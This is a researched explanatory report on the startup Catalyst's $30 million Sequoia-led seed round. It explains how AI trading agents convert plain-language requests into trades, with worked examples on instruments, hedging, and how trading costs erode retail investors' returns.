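# Catalyst's $30 million seed round and AI trading agents for everyday investors

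## What Catalyst announced and what is known about the company

Catalyst is a startup that builds AI trading agents for retail investors, individuals who invest their own money. A trading agent is AI software that can plan and place trades in a user's account, whereas an ordinary research tool only provides information. Justin Zheng and Dylan Iskandar founded the company in 2025. It came to public notice on 8 October 2026, when Fortune published Garfinkle's *Sequoia-backed Catalyst raises $30 million to build AI trading agents* (2026), which reported that the company had raised $30 million in a seed round led by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. A seed round is a startup's first substantial sale of shares to outside investors.

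By early December no second account of the round had appeared, so nearly everything publicly known about Catalyst comes from that one article. Most of the article's content came from the two founders and a partner at Sequoia. The main facts are probably right, since the round has seven named investors and any of them could have objected to a false report. The company's claims about its product and early trading are less reliable, because no outsider appears to have checked them.

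The $30 million is for Catalyst to spend on staff, software, licences or marketing. It is not customers' money to invest, and it is not evidence of how well the agents trade. The round's closing date is unknown because Garfinkle wrote only that Sequoia had led it "recently".

### The investors

Besides Sequoia, the named investors are Jump Trading, Peak XV, Lux Capital, AntiFund, Coinbase and Premji Invest. Peak XV was Sequoia's Indian and South-East Asian arm until the two separated in 2023. Lux Capital is a New York venture firm, and Premji Invest manages money for the Indian technology billionaire Azim Premji. Jump Trading and Coinbase both make money from trading itself. Jump buys and sells for its own account, and firms of that kind often take the other side of the public's orders. Coinbase runs a large US crypto exchange and earns fees when its customers trade. Either could be a useful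 supplier to Catalyst and could gain if Catalyst's users trade a lot. There is no public information on whether Catalyst sends them orders or has any agreement with them beyond the shares.

AntiFund is the venture firm of Jake Paul, the boxer and internet personality. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Paul sometimes promotes the firm's companies to his 4.4 million followers on X. It also reported that in 2023 he settled with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, over the illegal promotion of a crypto scheme. His reach has commercial value for a product aimed at the general public, but it also means that some future praise for Catalyst may come from a shareholder.

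George Robson, the partner who spoke for Sequoia, has a background in consumer finance. According to Sequoia Capital's profile *George Robson*, he built a product line at the banking app Revolut before he became an investor, and his portfolio includes Trade Republic, an app for buying funds, derivatives and crypto. Sequoia also lists among its companies the retail broker Robinhood, the exchange Kalshi and the trading firm Citadel Securities, which all depend on how much ordinary people trade. The same list includes FTX, the crypto exchange that misused its customers' money and collapsed in 2022, so Sequoia's backing is not a reliable sign that a company's customers are safe.

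### The founders and their product

Zheng is 25 and Iskandar is 21. They met as teenagers in 2019, over a poker game at a conference that the economist Tyler Cowen ran. According to Garfinkle, Zheng became interested in the cryptocurrency Ethereum in middle school, built a biometrics startup in high school with backing from the venture firm Village Global, and joined Sam Altman's crypto project Worldcoin in 2019. Iskandar published cybersecurity papers for the US Department of Defense while still at school.

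Two older pages fit these biographies, though the match rests on names, ages and subjects. BreakerMag's *Meet the Prize-Winning High Schooler Developing a Biometric Private Key* (2019) profiles an 18-year-old Justin Zheng, who had just been among the winners of a startup tournament with a 39-year-old business partner. Their early-stage project was a biometric version of the secret key that controls a crypto account. Zheng had first bought bitcoin with friends as a high school freshman, and they sold early and made $30. NSHSS's *Dylan Iskandar*, a 2021 scholarship profile, describes a Californian student who founded a leading school cybersecurity team and led research projects at national laboratories, including the Air Force Research Laboratory. These are strong technical records for people of that age, but none of the three accounts mentions work at a brokerage, an exchange or an investment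 fund, and Garfinkle named no colleagues who might have that experience.

The founders say users describe what they want in plain language, the agents turn this into a trading strategy, and the agents carry it out once the user accepts. According to Robson, a trader begins with a thesis, or view about what will happen, and Catalyst helps the trader see which instruments (such as shares, options or futures) would act on that view, keep costs down, and execute when the event happens. Garfinkle did not report whether users approve each order or a whole plan in advance, which matters a lot if the agent is to act at the exact moment of an event.

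Zheng's case for the product is that there are now too many new financial assets for any one person to follow, that AI can now follow them, and that no other company is really helping people preserve and grow their capital. The first two claims are at least arguable, but the third is wrong if he meant it literally. Automated advisers have managed portfolios for small savers for more than a decade, and Sequoia Capital lists one of them, FutureAdvisor, among its own companies. Catalyst would add an agent that trades on the user's own views.

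Iskandar offered a better example: "A farmer shouldn't need a hedge fund to be able to hedge." Hedging means taking a position that gains when something else you depend on loses value. A wheat farmer who sells wheat futures before the harvest is protected if the price falls but gives up the gain if it rises. Reducing that risk gives the farmer a definite reason to trade, which not everyone with an opinion about next week's prices has.

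Garfinkle could imagine "all sorts of ways" for the idea to go awry, and pointed to the rise of prediction markets and the normalisation of crypto as reasons to worry about how people might use or misuse the platform. Zheng told her, "We're not here to build a casino," and said the company was building education tools to explain safety and risk to each user personally. He also said he thought investing safely could be just as fun as sports gambling. Those two aims seem hard to reconcile, because much of the fun of sports betting comes from frequent bets with quick results. A product that recreates that fun will tend to encourage frequent trading, however good its explanations are. Until outsiders can see the education tools and any limits on losses or leverage, they can't judge whether Catalyst will do what Zheng intends.

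### The pilot and its trading volume

The only usage figure comes from a pilot, which Catalyst says generated "hundreds of millions" in trading volume over a couple of weeks. The pilot focused on power traders, who trade often and usually in large amounts, so even full results would be weak evidence about the everyday investors Catalyst eventually wants to serve. The company is now admitting people from a waitlist and expects to make the product widely available later. It has not disclosed the waitlist's length or a launch date.

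Trading volume is the total value of everything people buy and sell in a period. It is neither money invested nor profit, and it can be far larger than the amount people put in, partly because they can trade the same money repeatedly. Someone who buys $1,000 of shares and sells them at the same price that afternoon produces $2,000 of volume, and can do the same tomorrow with the same $1,000.

Leverage multiplies gains and losses by letting a trader hold a position larger than the money put up for it. With $20,000 and five times leverage, a trader holds a position of $100,000. A 1% rise in the price earns $1,000, or 5% of the trader's own money, and a 1% fall loses as much. A 20% fall would wipe out the $20,000, although the trading venue would usually close the position before then.

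As a rough formula, volume equals the traders' own money, times leverage, times two, times the number of round trips. Take an invented pilot with 100 traders who have $20,000 each, or $2 million in all. At five times leverage they hold $10 million of positions. One round trip a day makes $20 million of volume, and 14 days of this make $280 million, which a company could fairly describe as hundreds of millions. Very different pilots, equally invented, reach the same total:

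| Traders | Own money each | Leverage | Round trips each in 14 days | Own money in total | Trading volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $100,000 | 10 times | 28 | $500,000 | $280 million |
| 100 | $20,000 | 5 times | 14 | $2 million | $280 million |
| 10,000 | $1,000 | none | 14 | $10 million | $280 million |
| 1,400 | $100,000 | none | 1 | $140 million | $280 million |

Any of these rows could produce the published figure, although the focus on power traders makes the 10,000 small accounts unlikely. The figure also doesn't show whether the traders made money, because the volume is practically the same whether they gain or lose. If the average round trip in the 100-trader example gains 0.1% of the position, the group makes $10,000 a day and $140,000 over the two weeks, a 7% return on its $2 million. If the average round trip loses 0.1%, the group loses 7%.

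It is also unclear how Catalyst counted the total. It might include both the buy and the sell in each round trip or only one of them, and it might or might not include trades by the company's own staff. It is not public whether the pilot involved leverage or whether its users received any reward for trading.

Figures for the prediction market Polymarket offer a comparison, though they are not evidence about Catalyst. In Sacra's *Kurush Dubash, CEO of Dome, on unified API for prediction markets*, Dubash said about 1.4 million people had used Polymarket over two and a half years. Fewer than 8,000 of them, roughly 0.6%, had made over a thousand trades, and they accounted for 80% of the volume. Trading in a pilot that sought out power traders could easily be as concentrated.

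Quartz (2026) reported that crypto perpetual futures on Kalshi passed $1 billion in volume within a week of their launch. A perpetual future is a contract that tracks an asset's price with no expiry date, and people usually trade it with leverage. Kalshi already had a large public platform, so the comparison is loose, but a modest number of active traders could produce Catalyst's figure.

### What remains undisclosed

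Garfinkle's article leaves out most of what a customer or a later investor would need:

- **Valuation.** Without the price at which the investors bought in, nobody outside can work out what share of the company $30 million purchased.
- **Fees.** Catalyst might charge per trade, by subscription or as a share of profits, or take payments from the venues that receive its orders.
- **Users and their returns.** There is no user count for the pilot and no result, before or after costs.
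- **Markets served.** The investors' businesses and Zheng's history make crypto a reasonable guess, and Robson's talk of events would suit event contracts, which pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. Neither is confirmation. The countries are unknown too.
- **Registrations and custody.** It is unclear whether Catalyst or a partner is a registered broker-dealer (a US firm with permission to trade securities for customers or for itself) or investment adviser, and who holds the users' money.
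- **AI models.** The company may have trained its own or may be using another developer's.

The missing fee information is especially important because a trading business can make money while its customers lose it. *Portal Ventures-backed Vest raises $13 million to build a proprietary trading firm* (Grigera Naón, 2026), published the day before the Catalyst story, describes how many firms in a related business charge people for simulated trading accounts and profit whether those people succeed or fail. Vest says it shares in its traders' profits instead. Catalyst could resemble either model or neither.

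General web and news searches up to early December 2026 found no website or terms of service for the company, no post by Sequoia about the investment, no Form D and no later news. The searches did not directly cover EDGAR, the SEC's database of filings, or the US registers of brokers and advisers, so relevant records may exist, perhaps under a different legal name. Robson's profile did not list Catalyst in September, but that was before the announcement.

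A Form D is a short notice that a US company files with the SEC within 15 days of the first sale in a common type of private share offering. One from Catalyst would add roughly the details listed in Innolope's *Catch Bio, Inc*, a summary of an unrelated company's filing: the amounts raised and sought, the place of incorporation, the home city and the names of directors. It would not provide information about fees or users' returns. The absence of a Form D would not prove anything improper, since some startups raise money under a different exemption and don't file one.

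Searches for Catalyst also return organisations and products with similar names. General Catalyst is a large, unrelated venture firm that also invests in this field, so a headline such as Tech.eu's *General Catalyst backs 17-year-old Austrian's quant trading startup* (2026) is easy to mistake for news of Catalyst. In March, Outcast Ventures (2026) launched a programme called Catalyst that matches startup founders with one another. Searches for SEC filings bring up Catalyst Acquisition, a shell company that raised $200 million in July to buy a media business, according to Renaissance Capital's *SPAC Catalyst Acquisition prices $200 million IPO, targeting traditional and digital media* (2026). The app in Product Hunt's *Catalyst AI Advisor* is a voice assistant.

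The most misleading namesake is a trading agent entered in a contest run by the crypto exchange Bitget. Its page shows 40 trades, a largest fall from peak value of 13.96%, and a Sharpe ratio (return relative to volatility) of 2.564. No comparable figures have been found for Zheng and Iskandar's company.

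## How a plain-language request becomes a trade

Robson described Catalyst's work for a trader as four steps: exploring a thesis, surveying the instruments that could be used to act on it, reducing the cost, and executing the trade when the event happens. Iskandar expects the software to do nearly all of this. He told Garfinkle that people will "simply state an intent" and the agents will work out the rest. That leaves the agents a lot to work out, because a broker or exchange can only act on an order that specifies what to buy or sell, how much, on what price terms and for how long, and an ordinary request usually contains only one or two of these details.

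Catalyst has not published how its software fills in the others. Public descriptions of Robinhood Agents, from the US retail broker, and Co-Invest, from a trading platform called Liquid, cover much of the same process. They show how the steps can work, but Catalyst may handle any of them differently.

### How a language model places an order

A language model produces text, so it needs other software to look up a price or buy a share. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, a pre-release document for employees who tested the product, describes the agent as an outside developer's model plus tools, skills and a memory of the user's holdings and past conversations. A tool is a small program with one job, such as fetching a share price. The model reads the request, picks a tool and supplies its inputs. It then uses the result to pick the next tool, and continues until it has an order to propose.

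In May, Robinhood (2026) first offered its tools to customers who already had an AI agent, who could connect it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets agents use outside apps and services. Any compatible agent can call the tools, whether it runs on Claude, ChatGPT or Grok. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* explains that the agent can read the balances, positions and order history in all of the customer's Robinhood accounts, but can trade only in one account that the customer sets up for it. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the brokers eToro and Public and the exchange Coinbase have similar connections.

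One of the requests Roberts gives as an example is "Buy $200 of Ford stock". Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists the tools in an early version that handled only shares, and an agent could use them on this request roughly as follows:

1. Search for "Ford" and find its ticker, F.
2. Read the account's buying power to check that $200 is available.
3. Fetch the current price. At an invented $12.50, $200 buys 16 shares.
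4. Check that the share is open for trading, and whether the broker sells fractions of it in case the sum doesn't come out even.
5. Submit a simulated order, which returns any warnings.
6. Show the order to the user and, if the user accepts, place the real one.
7. Read the order's status to see whether it has gone through.

A request to buy $200 of Ford is easy to handle because the user has already made every important decision. The request names the stock and the amount, and "buy" with no condition means buy now. Here a language model does little more than save the user a few taps.

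In September Robinhood (2026) announced a version inside its own app, for people with no agent to connect. The user names the agent, opens a separate account for it and picks a model. The choices Roberts saw were GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol from OpenAI and Opus 4.8 from Anthropic. Users can also subscribe to data from outside companies, including data on unusual options trades, social media chatter and the weather. By mid-November, according to the financial comparison site Finder, agents on Robinhood could trade shares, options and crypto. They could not trade futures or event contracts, or place orders that combine several options.

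Co-Invest instead puts the trading platform inside the chatbot. According to The Block's *Liquid launches Co-Invest app* (2026), someone using ChatGPT or Claude can deposit money, ask about a market and place a trade in one conversation. The app covers more than 500 markets, including crypto, shares, currencies, positions on Polymarket and stakes in companies that have not yet gone public. Liquid's founder, Franklyn Wang, said it relies on ChatGPT for the writing but supplies its own data, such as headlines and other traders' positions. This division is sensible because a model that answers from memory will give an old price. Wang conceded that the model may still produce incorrect output.

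### Exploring the thesis

On the Product Hunt launch page, *Co-Invest*, a commenter asked Liquid whether the app would respond to "buy some ETH when it dips" by asking for clarification, setting a conditional order, or waiting for confirmation. (ETH is the Ethereum network's coin.) Liquid replied only, "It is for explicit confirmation". So the user can usefully see a trade before it happens, but the reply doesn't explain how the app turns "some" and "dips" into numbers.

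The numbers used to define a dip can make a large difference. In a hypothetical example, ETH costs $3,000 when the user makes the request, climbs to $3,300, slips to $3,135 and a few days later reaches $2,850. If a dip means 5% below the highest price since the request, the agent buys at $3,135. If it means 5% below the price at the time of the request, the agent waits for $2,850 and gets 10% more ETH for the same money. A user who meant a 10% fall from $3,000 would not want the agent to buy at either price.

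The agent also needs an amount, a time limit and a tolerable loss. It has to establish whether to buy once or at every dip, and whether "ETH" means the coin itself or a leveraged contract that tracks it. A complete request might be "Buy $500 of ETH once, if the price reaches $2,850 before 5 p.m. on Friday. Pay no more than $2,865. Sell if the price then falls to $2,565." The last condition limits the loss to roughly $50, provided the sale goes through near that price.

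The software can look up some of these facts, such as the current price and the balance. It can guess others, perhaps from past trades. A user who has always bought $500 at a time probably wants $500 again. But it can't look up how much the user can afford to lose, and a bad guess about that does the most damage. This makes it difficult to let people "simply state an intent," as Iskandar wants. The agent has to ask some questions to avoid making the user's decisions, but asking eight before every trade would be tedious. A reasonable compromise is to fill in the likely values and show the complete rule, with the guesses marked, before the user accepts it.

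Requests that look precise can leave out necessary details too. One example in Robinhood's overview tells the agent to buy $100 of ROAR stock whenever its price falls by at least 2% in a day. The employee agreement allowed automated tasks to run as often as once a minute. Suppose ROAR is down 2% at 2 p.m. and stays there until the market closes at 4 p.m. A program that checks every minute and buys whenever the condition holds will place 120 orders and try to spend $12,000, when the user almost certainly meant $100. To avoid this, the program must record that it has already bought that day. The rule also has no overall limit, so if the stock fell 2% on 20 separate days, the program would spend $2,000 without any further decision by the user.

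To explore a thesis, the agent should fill in the blanks and also work out what has to be true for the trade to make money. For example, a bet that cheaper oil will help airlines makes money only if oil gets cheaper, the airlines didn't fix their fuel prices months earlier, and their shares haven't already risen in expectation. Language models are well suited to checking the first two conditions, which calls for reading and summarising. Robinhood suggests asking its agents for the case for and against a share. The third condition is much harder to check, because other investors have read the same material and their trades have already moved the price.

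### Surveying the instruments

The same view can lead to very different results depending on the instrument. Suppose a retail investor has $1,000 to invest and thinks a fund priced at $100 a share will rise over the next month. The prices are again invented, and the results leave out fees.

The simplest choice is to buy ten shares of the fund. The investor then gains or loses $10 for each $1 move in the price, and can keep the shares past the end of the month if the rise is late.

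A call option is the right, but not the obligation, to buy something at a fixed price until a set date. A standard US contract covers 100 shares. If the right to buy at $100 costs $5 a share, one contract costs $500 and the investor can buy two. If the fund ends the month at $110, the right to buy 200 shares at $100 is worth $2,000, a profit of $1,000. At $103, it is worth $600, so the investor loses $400 despite being right about the direction. At $100 or below, it expires worthless.

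With a perpetual future at ten times leverage, $1,000 supports a $10,000 position. Each 1% move in the price is a gain or loss of $100, and a fall of about 10% wipes out the stake, or nearly all of it if the venue closes the position first. Buyers and sellers also pay each other small, regular sums called funding, which keep the contract's price near the asset's.

An event contract might pay $1 if the fund ends the month at $97 or higher, and nothing otherwise. At 60 cents each, $1,000 buys 1,666 contracts. If the event happens, they pay $1,666, a profit of $666, whether the fund finishes at $97 or $150. The average profit per contract is $1 times the probability of the event, minus the 60 cents paid, so the purchase makes sense only for someone with good reason to think the probability is above 60%.

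| Fund's price after a month | Ten shares | Two call options | Perpetual future at ten times leverage | 1,666 event contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $90 | −$100 | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |
| $95 | −$50 | −$1,000 | −$500 | −$1,000 |
| $100 | $0 | −$1,000 | $0 | +$666 |
| $105 | +$50 | $0 | +$500 | +$666 |
| $110 | +$100 | +$1,000 | +$1,000 | +$666 |
| $120 | +$200 | +$3,000 | +$2,000 | +$666 |

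The table's results for the perpetual future hold only if the price never fell far enough during the month to close the position. If the fund drops to $90 in the first week and then recovers to $110, the shares, the options and the event contracts all make money by the end of the month, but the holder of the perpetual future loses the full $1,000 in that first week.

The instruments are also bets on slightly different outcomes. The call option suits someone who expects a sharp rise before a deadline, while the event contract suits someone who thinks the fund will hold its value, since the contract pays even if the fund falls a little. So an agent that picks the instrument also decides much of what the investor is betting on, and an investor who accepts its proposal without seeing a comparison like the table above has not really made that choice.

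Given the loss an investor will tolerate, the agent can base the position size on that figure instead of the cash available. Suppose the investor will accept a $50 loss and would sell if the fund fell from $100 to $95. That 5% fall would lose $50 on a $1,000 position, so $1,000 is the right size for either shares or perpetual futures. With the perpetual future, the investor would put up $100 instead of $1,000. Used this way, leverage ties up less cash without adding much risk. It becomes dangerous when the agent treats the whole account balance as the stake.

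An agent can propose only instruments that its platform carries. Of the four in the table, agents on Robinhood could trade the shares and the options in November. Robinhood already sells perpetual futures in Europe on assets including gold, silver, crude oil and the euro, with leverage of up to ten times, according to Reuters' *Robinhood expands perpetual futures offering in Europe, plans crypto launch in UK*. It also plans a US version, with leverage of up to ten times on bitcoin and ETH and three times on other coins, according to 卜's *睡着觉也能炒股* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Co-Invest sends orders to venues that include Hyperliquid, Lighter and Ostium, which deal mainly in perpetual futures. Someone who asks it for a company's shares may therefore get a contract that tracks the share price but gives no ownership of the company, and a good proposal would make that obvious.

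### Reducing the cost

Comparing prices is tedious arithmetic, so this is probably the step where software has the clearest advantage over a person. The agent has to fetch live quotes, check how much is available at those prices, add the fees and work out the total for the time the investor plans to hold the position. The holding period can change which option costs least, because the perpetual future has a recurring funding charge and the shares do not. If funding on the $10,000 perpetual future costs 0.01% of the position every eight hours, the investor pays $1 each time and $90 over 30 days, which is 9% of their $1,000.

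The agent must also choose an order type. A market order trades at once at the best prices available. A limit order sets the worst price the investor will accept, and may never go through. For ten shares of a heavily traded fund the difference is usually pennies, but in a market with few buyers and sellers it can make the trade no longer worthwhile. Suppose sellers offer only 500 of the event contracts at 60 cents and the rest at 66 cents. A market order for all 1,666 costs about $1,070, an average of 64 cents each, so the event now has to be more than 64% likely for the purchase to be worthwhile. A limit order at 60 cents keeps the original price but buys only 500 contracts.

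A cheaper instrument can be a worse way to act on the same view. An option to buy the fund at $105 might cost $3 a share, compared with $5 for an option to buy at $100, but the investor would break even only if the fund reached $108, rather than $105. An agent that only minimises the price of an option will tend to choose ones that rarely pay off. Once the user has settled on a bet, cost is a good basis for choosing between two ways of making it.

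### Executing when the event happens

If the event is a price level, the agent may not need to watch for it. Brokers have long offered stop orders, which wait in the broker's system and become market orders when the price reaches a chosen level. Co-Invest lets users set one to limit a loss and another to take a profit. These orders are dependable, but they don't guarantee a price. Suppose our investor with ten shares sets a stop at $95, the fund closes at $97, and bad news overnight makes it open at $88. The order then sells at about $88, for a loss of $120 instead of the $50 the investor had planned for.

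More complicated conditions have to be checked repeatedly. Robinhood plans to do this with Loops, a feature that turns a strategy into a standing instruction. The company's examples are a Loop that checks the market every morning and trades if certain conditions hold, and one that looks for opportunities overnight. When the agents launched in September, Robinhood's announcement described Loops as coming soon, though Roberts's article could give the impression that they launched the same day. Robinhood's product page, *Put institutional power to work*, still described them as coming soon at the end of October, and Finder still listed them as a future feature in mid-November. Liquid has also promised a product for full automation.

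An agent that checks a condition only once each morning will miss a change that happens at noon and reverses by three. More frequent checks reduce that problem but give a badly written rule more chances to trigger. Whenever the condition is met, the agent should confirm again that the market is open, the account still has the money, and the price is still within the limit the user accepted.

Requests that depend on news are harder to automate than those that depend on prices. "Buy when the Federal Reserve cuts interest rates" needs a definition of a cut and a source to confirm that one has happened. Trading firms have programs that react to such announcements in a fraction of a second, whereas a language model needs at least a moment to read the news, and a user who has to approve the order may take an hour. If investors expected the cut, the price will have moved before the announcement,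 and if they didn't, most of the move will probably be over before the order arrives. Robson's promise to execute "exactly when that event happens" is therefore less useful than it sounds to someone who hopes to profit from the event itself, though it is more useful to people who have a reason to trade even if others trade first.

### The farmer's hedge

Iskandar's farmer is one of those people. Suppose she grows corn and in June expects to harvest 20,000 bushels in the autumn. December corn futures trade at $4.50 a bushel, and each standard contract on the Chicago exchange covers 5,000 bushels. She can lock in $4.50 a bushel for the whole expected crop by selling four contracts. At harvest she normally sells the crop to a local buyer and buys back the futures instead of delivering it to the exchange. The gain or loss on the futures offsets the change in the price of corn.

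If corn is at $4.00 by then, the crop brings in $80,000. The futures, which she sold at $4.50 and buys back at $4.00, gain 50 cents on each of 20,000 bushels, or $10,000, so she ends with $90,000. If corn is at $5.20, the crop brings in $104,000 and the futures lose $14,000, which also leaves her with $90,000. She gives up the chance to earn more if prices rise, but she knows in June what the crop will earn.

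That certainty depends on a full crop. If half of it fails and the price is $5.20, she sells 10,000 bushels for $52,000 but still loses $14,000 on the futures. That leaves her with $38,000, instead of the $52,000 she would have had without the hedge. She had no corn to match two of her four contracts, so those two were just a bet that the price would fall. A drought that halves her crop may well hurt other growers too and push the price up.

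She could hedge only half the crop by selling two contracts. Or she could buy put options, which give her the right, but not the obligation, to sell at $4.50. At a hypothetical price of 25 cents a bushel, options covering 20,000 bushels would cost $5,000.

| Harvest and price of corn | No hedge | Four futures sold | Two futures sold | Put options on 20,000 bushels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 bushels at $4.00 | $80,000 | $90,000 | $85,000 | $85,000 |
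| 20,000 bushels at $5.20 | $104,000 | $90,000 | $97,000 | $99,000 |
| 10,000 bushels at $4.00 | $40,000 | $50,000 | $45,000 | $45,000 |
| 10,000 bushels at $5.20 | $52,000 | $38,000 | $45,000 | $47,000 |

No column is best in every row. The four futures contracts give the steadiest income if the harvest is good and the worst result if the harvest fails while the price rises. The choice depends on how sure she is of her harvest and how bad a year the farm could survive, and she has far more information about both than any software does.

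The table also assumes that she can keep the futures until harvest, which takes cash. A seller of futures puts down a deposit, called margin, and the exchange settles gains and losses every day. When the price rises by 20 cents, four contracts lose $4,000, and if her deposit falls below the required minimum, the broker demands more money in a margin call. If corn reaches $5.20 in July, she has to cover $14,000 of losses while the corn that would offset them is still in the field. If she doesn't pay, the broker can close the position. If that happens and the price then drops to $4.00 by harvest, she sells the crop for $80,000 and has $66,000 left after the loss, less than if she had hedged to the end or never hedged. The put options avoid this danger because she pays for them in full at the start.

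Futures protect her from changes in the national price, but not from local differences. Her local grain buyer may pay more or less than the futures price, depending on transport costs and how much corn is in the area. Farmers call this difference the basis. Suppose her buyer normally pays 30 cents below the futures price. With futures at $4.00, she gets $3.70 a bushel, or $74,000, plus $10,000 from the hedge. She had therefore locked in about $84,000, not $90,000. If a large local harvest widens the gap to 50 cents, she ends with $80,000.

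An agent would need quite a lot from her before it could propose any of this responsibly:

- How much corn does she expect, and how small could the harvest plausibly be?
- Has she already agreed a price with a buyer for part of it? If so, hedging the same bushels again would turn the extra contracts into a bet.
- Does she have crop insurance, and does it cover a poor harvest, a low price or both?
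- When and where will she sell? The date determines which futures month to use, and the place determines which local prices to compare.
- How much cash or credit could she produce at a day's notice for a margin call?
- What is the least the farm must earn this year to pay its debts and plant again?
- Would she rather give up the gain from a higher price, or pay a known sum now to keep it?

Almost none of the answers would be in a brokerage account, so an agent with full access to her balances and order history would still have to ask, even about whether she grows corn. "I'm worried that corn will fall" could come from a farmer or from someone with an opinion about corn, and the order to sell four futures contracts would be the same. That order would remove most of the farmer's price risk, but it would create a new risk for the other person, whose losses would grow as long as the price kept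 rising.

In November an agent on Robinhood could not have placed her order, because it could not trade futures. Finder recommended the rival broker Webull for that. An agent restricted to shares and single options might have suggested put options on a fund that holds corn futures, which would help, but with the added risk that the fund's price would not track hers. Catalyst has not disclosed whether its agents can trade corn futures. She may not need futures, because many grain buyers will agree a price in June for autumn delivery, though a platform that earned its money from trades would have little reason to suggest this. Such an agreement has no margin calls and no uncertainty about the local price, but she would still owe the corn if her crop failed.

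## What frequent trading costs ordinary investors

The farmer sells her futures once and buys them back once, so trading costs hardly matter to her. They matter far more to someone who trades every day on an opinion about prices, because they can make that person lose money even if the opinion is right more often than wrong. Catalyst has not disclosed its fees, but costs at other brokers and exchanges give a fair idea of what users of any trading agent will pay.

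### From a correct view to a profit

Many US brokers charge no commission on shares, so the main cost of a small order is the spread, the gap between the buying and selling prices. An investor who buys a share at $100.05 and immediately sells it at $99.95 loses 10 cents, or 0.1%, on the round trip, although the market hasn't moved. Schwarz, Barber and colleagues (2025), in *The “Actual Retail Price” of Equity Trades*, measured this cost by sending 85,000 simultaneous market orders through six accounts at five brokers. The average round trip cost between 0.07% and 0.46%, depending on the account. The costs differed because wholesalers, the trading firms that fill retail orders away from the exchanges, gave different brokers different prices for the same trade.

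Event contracts can cost much more to trade. *Makers or Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) reproduces the orders waiting on Kalshi in May 2025 for a contract that paid $1 if US consumer prices had risen by more than 0.3% in April. A buyer could get it for 32 cents but could immediately resell it for only 28 cents. Kalshi also charged anyone who accepted a waiting offer a fee of 7% × price × (1 − price), with the price in dollars, or about 1.5 cents on the purchase and 1.4 cents on the sale. Buying and immediately selling would therefore have lost about 7 of the 32 cents. Someone who held the contract until the result avoided the cost of selling, but because of the purchase fee, the event had to be more than 33.5% likely, rather than 32%, for the trade to be profitable on average.

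Kalshi's fee is a larger share of the stake on cheaper contracts. It is 6.3% at 10 cents, 3.5% at 50 cents and 0.7% at 90 cents. Traders can reduce it by placing a limit order and waiting for someone to accept, which makes them "makers" instead of "takers". In the fee schedule used by *PredictionMarketBench* (2026), a test for trading agents, a maker pays 0.44 cents on a 50-cent contract and a taker pays 1.75 cents.

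A large order also moves the price against the person who places it, as in the earlier example of the 1,666 event contracts. In the inflation market, even a $50 order would have used up the offers at 32 cents. A retail investor who buys a few shares of a large company rarely has this problem, but thousands of them could have it at once if their agents all place the same trade on the same morning.

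Holders of perpetual futures may pay funding as well. At the rate in the earlier example, a year of funding costs about 11% of the position, which at ten times leverage is more than the investor's whole stake. Holders can also receive funding instead of paying it, so an agent has to check the current rate.

Frequent trading can also increase the tax on whatever profit is left. The US taxes gains on shares held for a year or less at the same rates as wages, and longer-term gains at lower rates. Suppose an investor pays 24% on short-term gains and 15% on long-term gains, and her $10,000 grows by 8% a year for 20 years with no dividends. If she sells and reinvests within each year, paying the tax from the proceeds, she ends up with about $32,600. If she sells only at the end, she has about $41,100 after tax. Frequent traders can also run into the wash-sale rule, which stops them from deducting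 a loss straight away if they buy the same share within 30 days of selling it. An agent that repeatedly trades the same few shares could trigger this rule many times a year without its user noticing.

The last cost, a new one, is for the AI model itself. Robinhood charges for most of its agents' models by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word, though Roberts reports that the lower-end GPT-6 Luna is free until the end of 2026. Executives told him that most transactions would cost a negligible amount. That is plausible for "Buy $200 of Ford stock" but less plausible for an agent that watches the market all day. If each check used 20,000 tokens at a hypothetical price of $5 per million, it would cost 10 cents. One check every trading morning would then cost $25 a year, which is 2.5% of a $1,000 account but 0.025% of a $100,000 one. A check every minute the market is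 open would cost about $9,750 a year, even if the agent never traded.

### How small costs add up

If each round trip of the whole account costs a fraction *c* of its value, and prices don't move, the share of the account left after *n* round trips is (1 − *c*)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to the cheapest and most expensive accounts that Schwarz and colleagues measured, and to a cost of 0.2% in between. It leaves out tax and the charge for the model.

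| Round trips of the whole account | Cost of 0.07% each | Cost of 0.2% each | Cost of 0.46% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a month (12 a year) | 0.8% lost | 2.4% lost | 5.4% lost |
| One a week (52 a year) | 3.6% lost | 9.9% lost | 21% lost |
| One every trading day (250 a year) | 16% lost | 39% lost | 68% lost |

At a cost of 0.2% a day, daily trading reduces $10,000 to about $6,060 in a year if the trader's picks break even before costs. Active strategies are usually compared with buy and hold, which means buying a fixed set of assets and not trading them. If buy and hold earned 8% that year, the daily trader's picks would have to gain 78% before costs to match it.

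Trading costs also determine how often a trader has to be right. Suppose every trade ends in either a 1% gain or a 1% loss. A trader who is right 55% of the time has a real ability to predict prices and gains an average of 0.1% per trade before costs. After paying 0.2% in costs, she loses an average of 0.1%. She would have to be right 60% of the time to break even at that cost, 53.5% in the cheapest account, and 73% in the most expensive.

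Leverage makes this worse because the investor pays the spread on the whole position. At ten times leverage, a cost of 0.2% of the position is 2% of the investor's own money. One round trip a day at that rate uses up half the stake in about seven weeks.

### The record of frequent traders

Barber and Odean (2000), in *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth*, studied 66,465 households with accounts at a large US discount broker between 1991 and 1996. The market returned 17.9% a year and the average household earned 16.4%, but the households that traded most earned only 11.4%. Over six years, $10,000 would grow to about $26,900 at the market's rate and $19,100 at the most active households' rate. Commissions were far higher then, so the gap is a poor guide to what share trading costs today. The records also cover only one broker, and some households may have had money elsewhere.

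A much newer and larger study comes from India, where cheap apps have drawn millions of people into options. *Profitability of Individual Traders in the Equity Derivatives Segment (FY25–FY26)* (Patankar and Rath, 2026), written for the Indian markets regulator, SEBI, covers 7.86 million individuals, about 90% of those who traded futures and options on shares and share indices. In the year to March 2026, 87.7% of them lost money after costs, down from 90.9% the year before. The average result was a loss of about ₹117,000, a little over $1,200. Newcomers lost money as often as people who had traded in earlier years.

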